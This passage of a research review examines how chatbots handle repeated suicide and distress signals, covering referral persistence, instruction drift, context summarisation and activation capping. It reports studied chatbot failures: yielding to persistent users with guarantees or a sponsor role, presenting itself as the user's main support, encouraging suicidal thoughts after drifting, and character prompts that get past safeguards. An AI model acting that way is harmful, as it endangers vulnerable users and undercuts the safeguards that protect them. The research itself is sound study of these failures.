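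The averages hide large differences between products. ChatGPT recommended suitable help in time slightly more often in the natural conversation than with the single prompt. Gemini did so 37.5 percentage points less often, and Doubao 87.5 points less often. Each figure is based on only eight series of messages. Liu and colleagues also can't tell what caused the gap, because the single prompt differed from the conversation in several ways. It left out the chatbot's replies, put the signals next to one another, and included an instruction to take all of them into account. That instruction alone may have produced some of the benefit.

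### Length and repetition

None of these experiments isolates the effect of repeating a distress signal. Kalinich and colleagues varied the amount and kind of text before a statement, but not how often the person had already written something similar. Liu and colleagues used messages that became more serious each time, so the fifth did not repeat the first. Salmani and Lewis studied repetition of a harmful request, not of distress, and they note that they cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the conversation's length, the user's accumulated messages or the assistant's earlier replies.

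Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, list "crisis fatigue" among the ways that mental health chatbots fail. They describe a chatbot that, after many mentions of distress over several sessions, begins to treat even worsening signals as routine. They did not measure how often this happens. The closest thing they observed was a chatbot's replies becoming more mechanical during a conversation, which accounted for 12 of the 67 failures they found in three small open models. Their search program deliberately steered conversations towards failure, so these numbers show that replies can become mechanical but not how common this is.

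Length and repetition might have opposite effects on recognition. A second mention of suicide a few turns after the first could make the risk easier to recognise, as the earlier messages did when Liu and colleagues put them side by side. The same mention 200 turns later might be harder to recognise because of everything in between. If a model's score stayed level over a long conversation full of distress signals, repetition could be raising it while length lowers it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare conversations of equal length with different numbers of earlier signals.

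## What models do when distress, or a refusal of help, is repeated

During a conversation, a model can get better at recognising distress while getting worse at another of the six parts of care. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in OLMo-2-32b, a model that anyone can download along with its training data.

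Judd and colleagues created five fictional clients for their test. Each client tells the model about the same seven risk factors for suicide in a random order, one per exchange (a user's message and the reply to it). The factors come from Franklin and colleagues' review of fifty years of research, and include hopelessness, a past suicide attempt, and stressful events such as losing a job. In July 2025, 40 mental health professionals and three trainees played the clients, putting every statement into their own words. They marked 829 replies in all, each before sending the next message.

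The participants marked whether each reply directly acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific service, and invited the client to say more. The odds that a reply acknowledged the risk rose by 62% about every two exchanges, so they were about 4.3 times as high in the seventh exchange as in the first. When a client mentioned past suicidal thoughts in the first exchange, the reply had a 27% chance of acknowledging the risk, which implies a chance of about 60% in the seventh.

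By the seventh exchange, the model was 16% as likely to invite the client to say more as it was in the first. For a client who mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% to 0.8%. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to find support, however long the conversation had gone on. It named a specific service in 41% of replies. These referrals declined slightly over the conversation, but the decline could easily be due to chance.

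OLMo's recognition improved as the conversation went on, but it made fewer invitations, so an evaluator who scored only one of the two could have concluded that its care got better or worse depending on which they chose. The rising concern view supports the better recognition, but the fall in invitations is harder to defend. Judd and colleagues call it a hazard, because someone who turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma may experience the withdrawal as rejection.

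The clients may have contributed to it. Participants were instructed not to react to the model's replies, and a therapist might also stop inviting a client who never accepts. But only 14% of replies contained an invitation, so a client had only about one invitation to ignore in a conversation of seven exchanges.

A bigger problem is that the number of risk factors always rose with the depth of the conversation, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The clients also disclosed something new each time instead of repeating themselves. Each participant scored the replies to their own messages, knowing how far the conversation had gone, and nobody else scored them. OLMo is also an older and fairly small model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

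### When the user declines help

In OLMo's conversations, the client never responded to a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user always declines it. The researchers ran 2,550 conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

The simulated user followed a fixed script that began with a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intent to act. Once a reply contained a referral, the user declined it, usually by saying they wanted to keep talking to the chatbot or to talk to nobody else. The user declined each further referral until a reply came without one or they had refused ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

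Persistence is the number of refusals before a chatbot stops recommending outside help, measured here from 0 to 10. Pointing to any person or service counted as a referral, even in passing. One model judge decided during the conversations whether each reply contained a referral, and a second judge agreed on 98.6% of replies.

The chatbots began in almost the same way. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

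The chatbots varied widely in how persistently they made referrals after the first refusal. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with flagship models at both ends of the range. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped making referrals after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still made a referral after the tenth refusal.

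The table gives results for seven of the chatbots. The first and last columns show shares of conversations, and the middle two show shares of the replies to refusals.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
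| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent chatbot, kept telling the user to contact someone else but neglected other parts of care. It almost never asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. No two of its 1,491 replies to refusals were worded the same, but they repeated the same advice.

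When users refused a referral, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped it at once but asked about safety in every reply to a refusal. In 76% of conversations, it recommended outside help again after the user had changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also among the least persistent chatbots, but it did so in only 1.3% of conversations.

The measure of persistence stops at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that spends one reply listening and gives the crisis line again in the next gets the same score as one that never mentions the line again. The script also changed the subject as soon as the referrals stopped, so we don't know what the less persistent chatbots would have done if the user had gone on talking about suicide.

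### What the chatbots wrote instead

Chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Across the 17 chatbots, the rank correlation between persistence in referring and this behaviour was −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation was nearly as strong (−0.74) when Nepal and colleagues compared only the replies to the first refusal, so the pattern isn't just a result of some chatbots receiving more refusals than others.

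In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers for two countries after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. When the user declined, it wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about safety, but did not mention outside help again. A person could reasonably take this reply as kindness, but it also accepts the user's idea that the chatbot can stand in for other people, and someone in that position may need to hear what a chatbot can't do. Gemini 3.7 Flash acknowledged its limits in 90% of its replies to refusals, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

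This behaviour is also the hardest to measure of those the study reports. Agreeing to continue the conversation didn't count, but it is hard to distinguish from offering support. The model judge agreed with a human rater on 84% of replies. In a sample of 200 replies, three other models found the behaviour in 15% to 28%, compared with 35% for the study's own judge. They also ranked the chatbots somewhat differently. The link is probably real, but its exact strength is uncertain.

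The chatbots rarely asked why the user had said no. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers to doing so. Some others guessed at a barrier and addressed it, for instance by saying that a crisis line is free and confidential. That might help, but only if cost or privacy was the problem. If the student with the job application hates talking on the phone, a chatbot that never asks will keep recommending phone calls.

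GLM 5.3 asked about barriers to accepting help most often, in 12% of its replies to refusals. The script contained no explanation for the refusals, so asking would have revealed little. Real people often explain or soften a refusal, and a chatbot might follow up on an explanation more often than it asks for one. Even so, asking about barriers was the obvious next step, and most of the chatbots readily asked about safety.

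### Severity and newer versions

On the rising concern view, a chatbot should be more reluctant to let the matter drop when the danger is greater. The chatbots were somewhat more persistent in that case. After accounting for other differences between chatbots, they persisted through 1.26 more refusals from a user who had said they would attempt suicide that day than from one who had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The chatbots differed from one another by nearly ten refusals, so persistence depended far more on the choice of chatbot than on which of these the user had disclosed.

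Severity had a larger effect after the change of subject. The chatbots returned to a referral in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and 68% of those that began with intent. Within a given chatbot, the odds were about ten times higher after a disclosure of intent. (That ratio is larger than the overall percentages suggest because some chatbots nearly always returned to the referral, whatever the user had disclosed, and others almost never did.)

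Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. Average persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. GPT-5.6 Luna was still referring after ten refusals in 66% of conversations, and its successor in 21%. The changes were small in the other three lines. Both Claude lines were already close to zero, and Google's Flash line fell from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because the newer version returned some empty replies, which ended the count.

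Lower persistence doesn't make a newer model worse if the model replaces badly timed referrals with something better. BN and colleagues criticised models for bringing up crisis lines where they didn't belong, and developers may have trained newer models to push less, though the data can't confirm that. In four of the five model lines, the newer versions also acknowledged their own limits less often. It would be strange to want that from a model that has just stopped recommending that users turn to other people.

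All these figures come from models tested without the instructions, filters and other additions of consumer apps. An app might show a crisis line in a banner even after the model has stopped mentioning one. The comparison among models is still fair because they all received the same script and settings.

### How many times should a chatbot ask?

An assistant can keep its care constant and still take a refusal into account, because a person who declines a crisis line has told it something new. The refusal could justify a different offer or a pause. But it isn't a reason to stop asking about safety, because the person may still be in danger.

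Never suggesting outside help again after one refusal is hard to justify. Nepal and colleagues note that refusal is an ordinary response to a referral. When people search online about suicide and see a crisis line's details, only a minority call. People with the worst symptoms also tend to be the least willing to accept help, a pattern researchers call help negation. A chatbot that treats the first refusal as final may therefore stop suggesting outside help soonest to the people who most need it.

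Giving the same recommendation ten times is also hard to justify. By the fifth time, the user has good reason to think the chatbot isn't taking in their replies. Morrin and colleagues warn that people may leave a system they find rigid, and once a user leaves, the chatbot can no longer refer them to help or ask about their safety.

GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to doing everything. It sustained 8.17 refusals on average while nearly always asking about safety and offering to keep talking. In most replies to a refusal, it advised the user to put anything dangerous out of reach, but it asked about barriers in only 1.6% of those replies. After the change of subject, it asked about safety in 91% of its replies, so a user who asked what people ate in the Middle Ages would usually get another safety question with the answer. Asking again may be right after a user discloses intent, but it could give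 someone who has had the same passive thoughts for years a reason to stop mentioning them.

Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches people such as teachers to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. Persuasion here means working out what stands in the way. The idea is consistent with the argument for changing the response, but nobody has tested whether it makes a chatbot's users more likely to get help. Programmes that encourage people to seek help for their mental health have improved attitudes but, on average, not behaviour. If persuasion often fails, the chatbot's own questions about safety matter more, because they can still help someone who accepts nothing else.

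### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't specify how the chatbot should respond after that first reply. The company must also publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

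The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant that people confide in could arguably fit the definition, though the law doesn't name any.

The law could be read as requiring a new referral every time a user mentions suicide, or as requiring only one. It doesn't mention refusals of help. In the script used by Nepal and colleagues, most refusals contained no new expression of suicidal thoughts, so the law might not require another referral even under the stricter reading. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 both gave the kind of referral the law calls for, but then responded in nearly opposite ways.

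From July 2027, companies must also report how many referral notifications they issued in the previous year. Referring one person ten times will count the same as referring ten people once each. The figure won't show whether anyone accepted the help, or what the chatbot did if they declined. The law's only rule about long conversations applies to users the company knows are minors. The company must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

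Other states have also been legislating. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counted around 100 chatbot bills across the country this year, 16 of which became law.

### When the user keeps asking for comfort

A chatbot can also respond to repeated distress by offering more support than it should. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user play 50 patients who kept seeking comfort from DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. Each conversation ran for up to 20 exchanges but ended as soon as the model crossed a boundary, such as by promising that the patient would definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist or caseworker, or presenting itself as the patient's main support.

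The researchers tested the models with the same 50 patients in two sets of conversations. In the first, the patient moved gradually from everyday troubles to demands for certainty or commitment, following a plan whatever the model replied. The models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of these conversations, after 9.21 exchanges on average. In the second, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the model seemed to be giving way. The models crossed a boundary at almost the same rate, 88%, but first did so after only 4.64 exchanges on average.

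Around half of the breaches were guarantees, and with patients who had panic disorder, all of them were, under both kinds of pressure. A chatbot has no basis for making such promises, and clinicians try to withhold the same kind of reassurance from patients with OCD.

About a fifth of the breaches involved a professional role. One patient, a 29-year-old father who was newly sober and distrusted the health system, wanted a private sponsor. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to hold him strictly accountable every night, in confidence. It also told him that it could not start a conversation or notice if he missed a check-in, both of which a sponsor is expected to do.

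The average of 9.21 exchanges doesn't measure how long a model's boundaries last, because the patient in the planned conversations saved the hardest demands for later. In one profile, the first six exchanges were about café work and a roommate. A breach in the ninth exchange may mean only that the patient didn't ask for a promise until the eighth. Cheng and colleagues also had no comparison group of patients who asked for comfort once, so some models might have given the same guarantee at the first request.

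The study is good evidence that persistent requests for comfort can lead models to make promises and take on roles, but we can infer little about ordinary users of current chatbots from its very high rates, including the 87% figure. The three models tested are now old. GPT-5.2 wrote the patients, played them and judged the replies, and it was trying to produce breaches. The researchers reviewed the conversations of 20 of the 50 patients to check that the recorded breaches met the criteria.

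OLMo offered fewer invitations as its clients disclosed more, while these models became more involved as their patients asked for more. The results don't necessarily conflict. OLMo's clients made statements and ignored the replies, whereas these patients made a request every time, which gives a model that tends to go along with users more to act on. But the models also differed, so the comparison can't establish that the users' behavior caused the different results.

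The two groups of researchers disagree about what a chatbot should do. When there are signs of self-harm, Cheng and colleagues want it to calm the person, change the topic and quickly provide human support, rather than keep chatting or try to persuade. Judd and colleagues count an invitation to keep discussing the danger as part of a good reply. Their position has better support. They cite a review which found that asking about suicide doesn't create suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and a larger analysis which found that treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. That research involved human helpers, but Cheng and colleagues give no evidence for changing the topic. A chatbot can ask what tonight has been like without making promises.

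### Help and harm in the same reply

Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make these users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

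Most models were still too willing to help with tasks such as suicide-related fiction or a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, though they increasingly urged the user to seek support in the same reply. This is an improvement, since older models were more likely to do harm without any such advice, but a referral doesn't make a reply safe. Sophie Rottenberg's log contained a plan that included a crisis line, and later a suicide note. A test that checked only for referrals would pass a reply containing both.

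Products also differ widely, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which tested public versions of six. Simulated users with suicidal thoughts or plans held 960 conversations, each 20 turns long by the study's count. A model judge checked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as affirming a harmful belief or acting as a substitute for professional care, and flagged any it found. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five flags.

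| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Character.AI and Replika, companion apps for friendship or romance, often responded without judgement, though they provided crisis referrals far less often than the general assistants (5.4% against 82.9%, by the study's measure). All 17 chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues gave a referral, but none was a companion app. California's rule is for companion chatbots, but the study used simulated users in a Singaporean setting, so it can't show whether the apps comply with the rule for users in California.

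GPT-5.5 also did better when the danger was greater, while Grok 4.3 did worse. GPT-5.5 had at least five flags in 23% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but only 10% of those about an explicit plan. For Grok 4.3, the share rose from 65% to 100%. The judge may have been more sensitive to harm when the user's messages were more explicit, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 improved.

The ranking depends on a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one of OpenAI's own products ranked second. Six outside experts approved the definitions the judge used, but they did not check its verdicts on the conversations. The best and worst products are far enough apart that a moderate bias would probably not reverse their order.

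Grok 4.3 fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, so most of its harmful replies did not come from a failure to notice the danger. Its successor, Grok 4.7, was among the most persistent chatbots in the test by Nepal and colleagues. In nine out of ten conversations, it still referred users to help after ten refusals. These results come from different versions and different tests, and Grok 4.7 may be safer in other ways too, but we can't tell from its referrals alone.

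## Why a model's behaviour changes as a conversation grows

If the student gets a weaker reply in turn 41 than in turn 3, and the difference isn't due to chance, the likely cause is the text in between. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for someone who repeats a distress signal. One implies that a short reminder should fix the problem, and another implies that the repetition itself does no harm.

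### Early instructions lose weight

A company's system prompt might tell its assistant to ask about safety whenever a user mentions suicide. Before a model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), a calculation called attention gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so as the conversation grows, that total is split between the instruction and a larger amount of other text.

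The simplest assumption is that every token gets the same weight. If the instruction has s tokens, the average turn has m tokens and the depth is d, then the instruction's share of attention is:

share = s ÷ (s + m(d + 1))

The extra 1 is for the message the model is answering. The table uses a 100-token instruction and 150-token turns. In the last column, each instruction token instead gets fifty times the weight of any other token.

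| Turn the model is answering | Share with equal weights | Share if the instruction counts fifty times |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40% | 97% |
| 3rd | 18% | 92% |
| 41st | 1.6% | 45% |
| 201st | 0.3% | 14% |

With equal weights, the instruction loses over nine-tenths of its share of attention between the student's two remarks, and with the heavier weighting it loses about half. Real weights depend on what the text is about, and a new mention of suicide could draw attention back to an instruction about suicide. A small share of attention can also be enough for the instruction to influence the reply, because a model has many layers and later text may already carry the instruction's effect. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the change but is only a rough guide to its size.

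In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much attention chatbots paid to their system prompts and how well they obeyed them. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight exchanges and gradually adopted its partner's instructions. In a smaller model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The simple formula, which gives every token equal weight, predicts a smooth decline with each token, so it is wrong about the shape. The published attention measurements cover only one of the model's many attention components, in 12 conversations.

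A model's attention to the system prompt and its obedience to it could both fall without one causing the other, so Li and colleagues forced the model to give the prompt more attention. It then followed its instructions more consistently but scored lower on a knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt also helped, and worked better late in the conversation.

LLaMA2 is an old model, but newer ones have the same problem. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models one instruction about style or format at the start of a fifty-exchange conversation. Their average accuracy in following it fell by 26% between the first exchange and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. In another version, the user replaced the instruction with a new one every few exchanges. Accuracy then returned to about its original level each time, although it often fell faster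 afterwards. Models can therefore still follow recent instructions in a long context. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes an early instruction as "buried" under thousands of tokens of the model's own replies.

In a conversation with someone in distress, this kind of decay should weaken behaviour that depends on the system prompt, such as following a rule to ask a particular question. Care that comes from training should be less affected, because training changes the model's parameters. Repetition plays no part in the decay, since forty turns about a cover letter would weaken the instruction just as much. Restating the instruction should reverse much of the decay, as it did after therapy transcripts in the study by Kalinich and colleagues.

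### The model copies its own replies

A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues. If the model had not asked about safety in its reply to the student's first remark, that omission would be part of the pattern it was continuing when she wrote again.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for this kind of copying in new replies that GPT-5.2 generated for 150 real conversations. In about 14% of the replies, a model judge found something wrongly carried over from earlier ones, such as a false fact or a task the user had moved on from. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, these errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, but the result is not very surprising, because a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in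 its context. In one retest, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, as if it had written them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, checking whether the final answer improves when the model's earlier replies are removed. They took 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller matched set, the gain was almost identical whether the replacements were short (0.069) or as long as the originals (0.068), so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

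There were large effects in both directions, which the average doesn't show. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures, though some answers would have changed on any second attempt. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its earlier replies, so a model's own replies can evidently help it as well as mislead it. None of the tasks involved distress; they included solving maths problems and writing database queries.

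The closest evidence about emotional support comes from *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), which analysed 322 real conversations with older models, including GPT-4. When a model used a supportive tactic in one reply, it used the same tactic in the next 50% to 56% of the time, nearly double the rate for human supporters. But a model can repeat a tactic without copying its earlier replies. If it validates people's feelings in 90% of its replies, it will usually do so twice running, even if it never receives the earlier ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a common template in single replies, where there was no earlier reply to copy, so some of the sameness must come from training.

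Copying earlier replies could still make care decline. Suppose a model leaves out the safety question 5% of the time after a reply that included it, and 60% of the time after a reply that didn't. If its first reply asks about safety, the chance of an omission is 5% in the second reply and about 11% by the tenth. These numbers are invented, but they show how occasional lapses can become more common without any process like fatigue. Copying can also protect care, because every thorough reply makes the next one more likely to be thorough. If models do copy in this way, their replies to the first few distress signals should affect the later ones.

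### Training on short exchanges

In 2024, Li and colleagues blamed instruction drift on developers training chatbots largely to continue text or give one good reply, when people use them for long conversations. Salmani and Lewis make a similar point about safety training, which they say mostly uses short, single prompts. If training rewards only a good first reply, it won't correct the copying or loss of early instructions that can develop later in a conversation.

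The safety decline that Salmani and Lewis measured began at a depth of about three or four, around the assistant's second reply, which is roughly where training on single prompts would stop helping. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because neither group compared otherwise identical models trained on short and long conversations. If it is right, a model with more training on long conversations would lose less of its care, whichever part of care was fading.

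### Users who persist

Models also tend to go along with what users want. This is called sycophancy, and training on human approval can encourage it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may contribute to the loss of early instructions. Salmani and Lewis think partial concessions make the problem worse, because they stay in the context and the model may build on them. If so, yielding to a user and copying earlier replies would reinforce each other.

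Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users who began with mild confusion about a moral problem, then became angry and challenged the chatbot. As the users became more emotional, the chatbot's replies were more likely to be shallow or repetitive, or to set weaker boundaries. But the users were designed to become more emotional with every turn, so the study can't separate the effect of emotion from that of the conversation's length. The users were also defending their own conduct, which is different from confiding in someone.

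A sycophantic model has much more to yield to when someone keeps demanding dangerous help or refusing a crisis line than when someone repeats that life feels unbearable and asks for nothing. When Nepal and colleagues' simulated user kept declining referrals, several chatbots soon stopped offering them but went on asking about safety in nearly every reply. This fits sycophancy, because the user had refused the referrals but not the safety questions, though the developers may also have intended this behaviour. Kalinich and colleagues' results fit too, since restating the instructions recovered much less of the loss after adversarial text than after therapy transcripts. If forgotten instructions had been the only problem, the reminder should have worked better after the adversarial text.

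### Older text gets cut or summarised

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so software shortens the conversation as it approaches the limit. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes three ways to do this, which are dropping text by a fixed rule, summarising it, and using a model trained to compress it. Coding agents usually summarise. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the software typically starts when the conversation reaches a set fraction of the limit. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a fraction of 80%, a conversation with 150-token turns would reach that point after more than a thousand turns. The student's chat would never come close, but one kept open for months might.

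Unlike the other causes, summarising the earlier conversation should change the model's behaviour suddenly. A summary of the student's chat might keep every detail of the job application but leave out her remark in the third turn. Her next remark would then look like the first, and the model might offer a crisis line she had already turned down. A summary that included the remark might still lose her wording or make it seem that the assistant had dealt with it. Each further summary can lose more. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

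However, summarising doesn't seem to change a model's general manner much. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with AI agents, mostly on coding. They copied the context at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but name Python after a real session. Across 169 summaries, the average change in this behaviour was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3.

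The change in manner appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards, and one short reminder largely reversed it. Its size is uncertain, because five model judges disagreed even on whether the average manner had moved towards or away from the assistant's. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed a good deal and GPT-6 hardly changed. A model could name a favourite language, which is harmless, and still respond well to someone in distress.

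### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when its character changes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a position in a space, where some directions correspond to recognisable traits.

The researchers told each of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and asked every character the same 240 questions. After a model judge removed the answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each character. They did the same for the models in their ordinary role as an assistant.

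In all three models, the characters differed most along a line from fantastical figures to professional roles such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the assistant's average position minus the characters' average position. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on another identity, and Qwen sometimes invented a human birthplace and career. Pushing them toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests.

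The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing. All three drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever AI played the user. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved the models away from the assistant end, while practical questions kept them near it.

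Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. If so, the student's second remark should move the model about as far as her first did, and asking for a stronger closing paragraph should bring it back. But users' messages also depend on what came before, and nobody repeated the same message to check.

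When the researchers gave a model a character and then asked it a harmful question, it was more likely to give a harmful answer the further it was from the assistant end, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Such answers were very rare near the assistant end. Further away, they also depended on the character, and a demon gave more of them than an angel at a similar distance.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping:

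h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula changes the activations only when the model drifts below τ. For example, if τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula moves it up by 2. The researchers set τ at about the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the formula in some of the later layers of Qwen and Llama.

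Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a character to get past a model's safeguards. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so at least a quarter of the replies would still have been harmful. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, which may make the result look better than it is.

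The evidence about users in distress comes from two case studies. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama and withdrew from other people, and the model drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. In the other, Qwen presented itself as the user's only companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, both models remained supportive and encouraged contact with other people, and Llama recognised serious distress. The cap did not simply make the models cold, which is encouraging, but these are two conversations chosen to illustrate the problem. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

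The three models were far from the most capable available, and one axis is unlikely to explain every kind of drift. Ding and colleagues found that a model's manner changed in long coding sessions, although coding had kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the assistant end. Ding and colleagues' sessions were much longer, and pushing activations along one axis did not reproduce the change. In *Social Priors* (2026), further training moved some models along the axis and changed which claims they endorsed, but capping barely changed those endorsements. *"Many Are My Names"* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant's character.

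### Is it fatigue?

Language models do not get fatigued, because they have nothing that use runs down and rest restores. If the student closes the chat and returns a week later, the model receives the same text as before and is just as likely to give a weak reply. Any drift disappears at once if she opens a new conversation.

A model can also recover in the middle of a long conversation. The models that Canaverde and colleagues tested followed a new instruction about as well as they had followed the first. An exhausted nurse may also do better briefly when someone reminds her of a rule, but she would still be exhausted.

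Habituation is a closer comparison. It means responding less to something that keeps happening, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. A model that copies its own brief replies could look habituated to distress. But copying tends to preserve whatever came before, including good care, while habituation weakens even a strong response. "In-context drift" is a better name because it doesn't assume that repetition is the cause.

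The table compares the main reasons human helpers respond less with what researchers have found in models.

| Why a human helper may do less | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Exhaustion, including compassion fatigue | None, because a model has no reserve to use up |
| Resentment towards someone who keeps coming back | None shown, though a model could imitate impatient human writing |
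| Having learned that repeated alerts carry little news | Possible if earlier signals make a new one look routine, but nobody has isolated this effect |
| Belief that someone else will act | Found in teams of AI agents working on other tasks |
| Giving in to someone who insists | Yes, especially under repeated requests |
| Forgetting an instruction | Similar in effect when early text loses weight or a summary leaves it out |

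The choice of word matters because it suggests a remedy. California's law requires companion chatbots to suggest breaks to minors. A break may help a teenager, but it has no effect on the model if the teenager returns to the same conversation.

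## Whether concern should carry over to the next conversation

Suppose the student finishes her job application and opens a new chat a week later to practise for the interview. Halfway through, she writes again that some nights it would be easier not to be here. An assistant without memory will treat this as a first disclosure. It will probably answer well, since the 17 chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested nearly always gave a referral in their first reply.

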